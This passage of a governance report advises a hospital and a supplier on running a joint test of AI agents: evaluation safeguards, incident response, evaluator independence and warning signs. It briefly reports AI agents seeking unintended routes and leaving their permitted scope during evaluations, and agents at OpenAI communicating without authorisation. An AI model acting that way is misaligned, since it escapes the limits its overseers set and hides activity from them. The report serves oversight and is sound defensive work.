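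These judgements are made with hindsight. The full terms of the companies' contracts aren't public, and nobody can test how the spring would have gone under a better contract. The incidents also took place between developers and a contractor, rather than in a live service with several companies' agents. But the hospital's joint test would rely on the same kind of shared environment, so the comparison is fairly close.

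### Remedies and joint investigations

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and then asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes them:

- keep the internet disconnected by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- test the environment for weaknesses under close human supervision before using it;
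- confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't;
- tell the model what it must not do, instead of only describing the environment;
- monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model leaves its permitted scope.

The hospital and the supplier can copy all five. The fourth takes almost no effort. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You must not contact any system outside Annex B" still applies, but "you have no internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

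Irregular reports that it has fixed the known issues, and it plans to publish a white paper on secure evaluations. A critic quoted by The Record objected that the company's account of the incidents gave no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. The hospital should hold its own incident reports to that standard. For example, a partner learns very little from "We have strengthened our controls" but can check "Since 3 March, the warehouse manager has tested the stop control every Monday and sent the hospital the result."

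Reid and colleagues advise the parties to settle how they will respond to a data leak together before one happens. For any serious incident, the hospital and the supplier could agree on this sequence:

1. Stop the agents and keep the logs, model versions and instructions as they are.
2. Tell the partner and anyone else whose systems or data the fault has affected.
3. Combine both logs into one timeline.
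4. Establish the cause, and find every other order that passed through the same fault.
5. Repair it, add the incident to the joint test as a new scenario, and restart only after the agents pass.

The companies often skip the search for other affected orders when they are hurrying to restart, yet Anthropic found its incidents only by going back through old runs.

For the worst incidents, an outsider should lead the investigation or at least review it. METR recommends this for developers, and wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The hospital could never get that access from its developers, but it could reasonably ask for the exact model version, the settings in use at the time and a chance to reproduce the failure.

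### Evaluators and the companies that pay them

An outside tester can settle arguments between partners only if both believe the results. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They set five conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier developers:

- **Independence.** The evaluator controls what it publishes, has no other significant business with the company, and receives no payment that depends on its findings.
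- **Several views.** The company admits more than one evaluator, with different expertise, and lets them disagree openly.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator can publish its methods, findings and terms of access, and can talk directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only within a time limit.
- **Protection.** The company can't sue or defund an evaluator for reasonable work that reaches unwelcome conclusions.
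- **Access.** The evaluator sees what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Current practice often falls short. Accenture, Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR. This is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR published the terms, and METR expects different terms for later work.

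Too little time can limit an evaluator as much as a veto does. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine Astra before its release, but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortened schedule.

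The evidence on whether companies act on outside findings is discouraging. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company had linked to the finding. In a wider group of 211 findings, 40 were followed by some kind of policy response, and only one of those responses was binding.

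These figures measure public evidence of action, so they may understate what companies did. A developer might fix a weakness quietly or decline to credit the evaluator. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also signed the open letter and may favour stronger oversight. But a hospital that relies on a supplier's outside audit can't see undocumented fixes either, so its contract should require a written answer to every finding, with either a date for the fix or a reason for not making one.

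Evaluators' dependence on payment from developers is harder to fix. The letter's signatories don't object to ordinary fees, but an evaluator that relies on repeat business has a reason to stay on good terms with its customers, even if no single payment depends on a result. ComplexDiscovery notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were clients of Irregular. Nothing suggests that this caused the misconfiguration, but it gives a contractor and its customers a shared interest in describing a failure mildly. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it discloses that it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free computing power, which encourages a "cordial relationship". Experts with no ties to the developers are also scarce.

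Two partners with different interests can limit each other's influence over a tester, which a single developer can't do alone. If a joint test costs $40,000, the hospital and the supplier can each put $20,000 into an account before it starts, and the tester receives the money whatever it finds. Either partner can nominate the tester, but both must agree to dismiss it. The tester sends its report to both at the same time. These terms don't help if both partners want the launch to go ahead, so the hospital should also send the report to someone who gains nothing from it, such as its patient-safety committee. The signatories of the White House Accord, who have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, could use similar terms.

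### Signs that an interim standard is failing

A standard can fail even when everyone says they follow it. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's report that a team noticed unauthorised communication between its agents in late May 2026, but nobody escalated it. In both cases the company could detect the fault and someone saw the evidence, but the process failed at the next step.

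The hospital and the supplier can review these signs together every month:

| Sign | Likely causes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes an exception without a written reason | The rule doesn't fit the work, or staff have stopped taking it seriously | Suspend the exception until both companies sign a reason and an end date. If it recurs, rewrite the rule |
| A notice arrives late | Nobody owns the duty, or the company's own supplier told it late | Find out who knew and when. After a second late notice in three months, lower the approval limit to $2,000 until notices arrive on time |
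| An update goes live without a test | Staff bypassed the process, or the developer didn't announce the change | Return to the last tested version, or stop the agents until the new one passes |
| Staff dismiss nearly every alert | The monitor is poor, or reviewers have too many alerts | Have the other company recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts, then adjust the monitor or add reviewers |
| Nobody reports any incidents while orders increase | The system works well, or people have stopped looking | Compare the reports with returns and complaints, and plant a harmless fault to see who finds it |
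| The stop takes longer in each drill | Staff have changed, or someone has added a system that the control doesn't reach | Repair the control before taking any more orders |
| The tester gets less time or access than agreed | A launch date is taking priority | Treat the test as incomplete and move the date |
| A finding stays open for more than 30 days | The repair has no owner or budget | Refer it to both directors, and restrict the affected action until they decide |

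The companies should stop the agents immediately if they find an untested update they can't reverse or a stop control that doesn't work, since either could make the next fault much larger. For the other signs, they can take a few days to find the cause. If the two companies disagree about what a sign means, they should take the stricter action until they agree, so that neither gains by prolonging the dispute.
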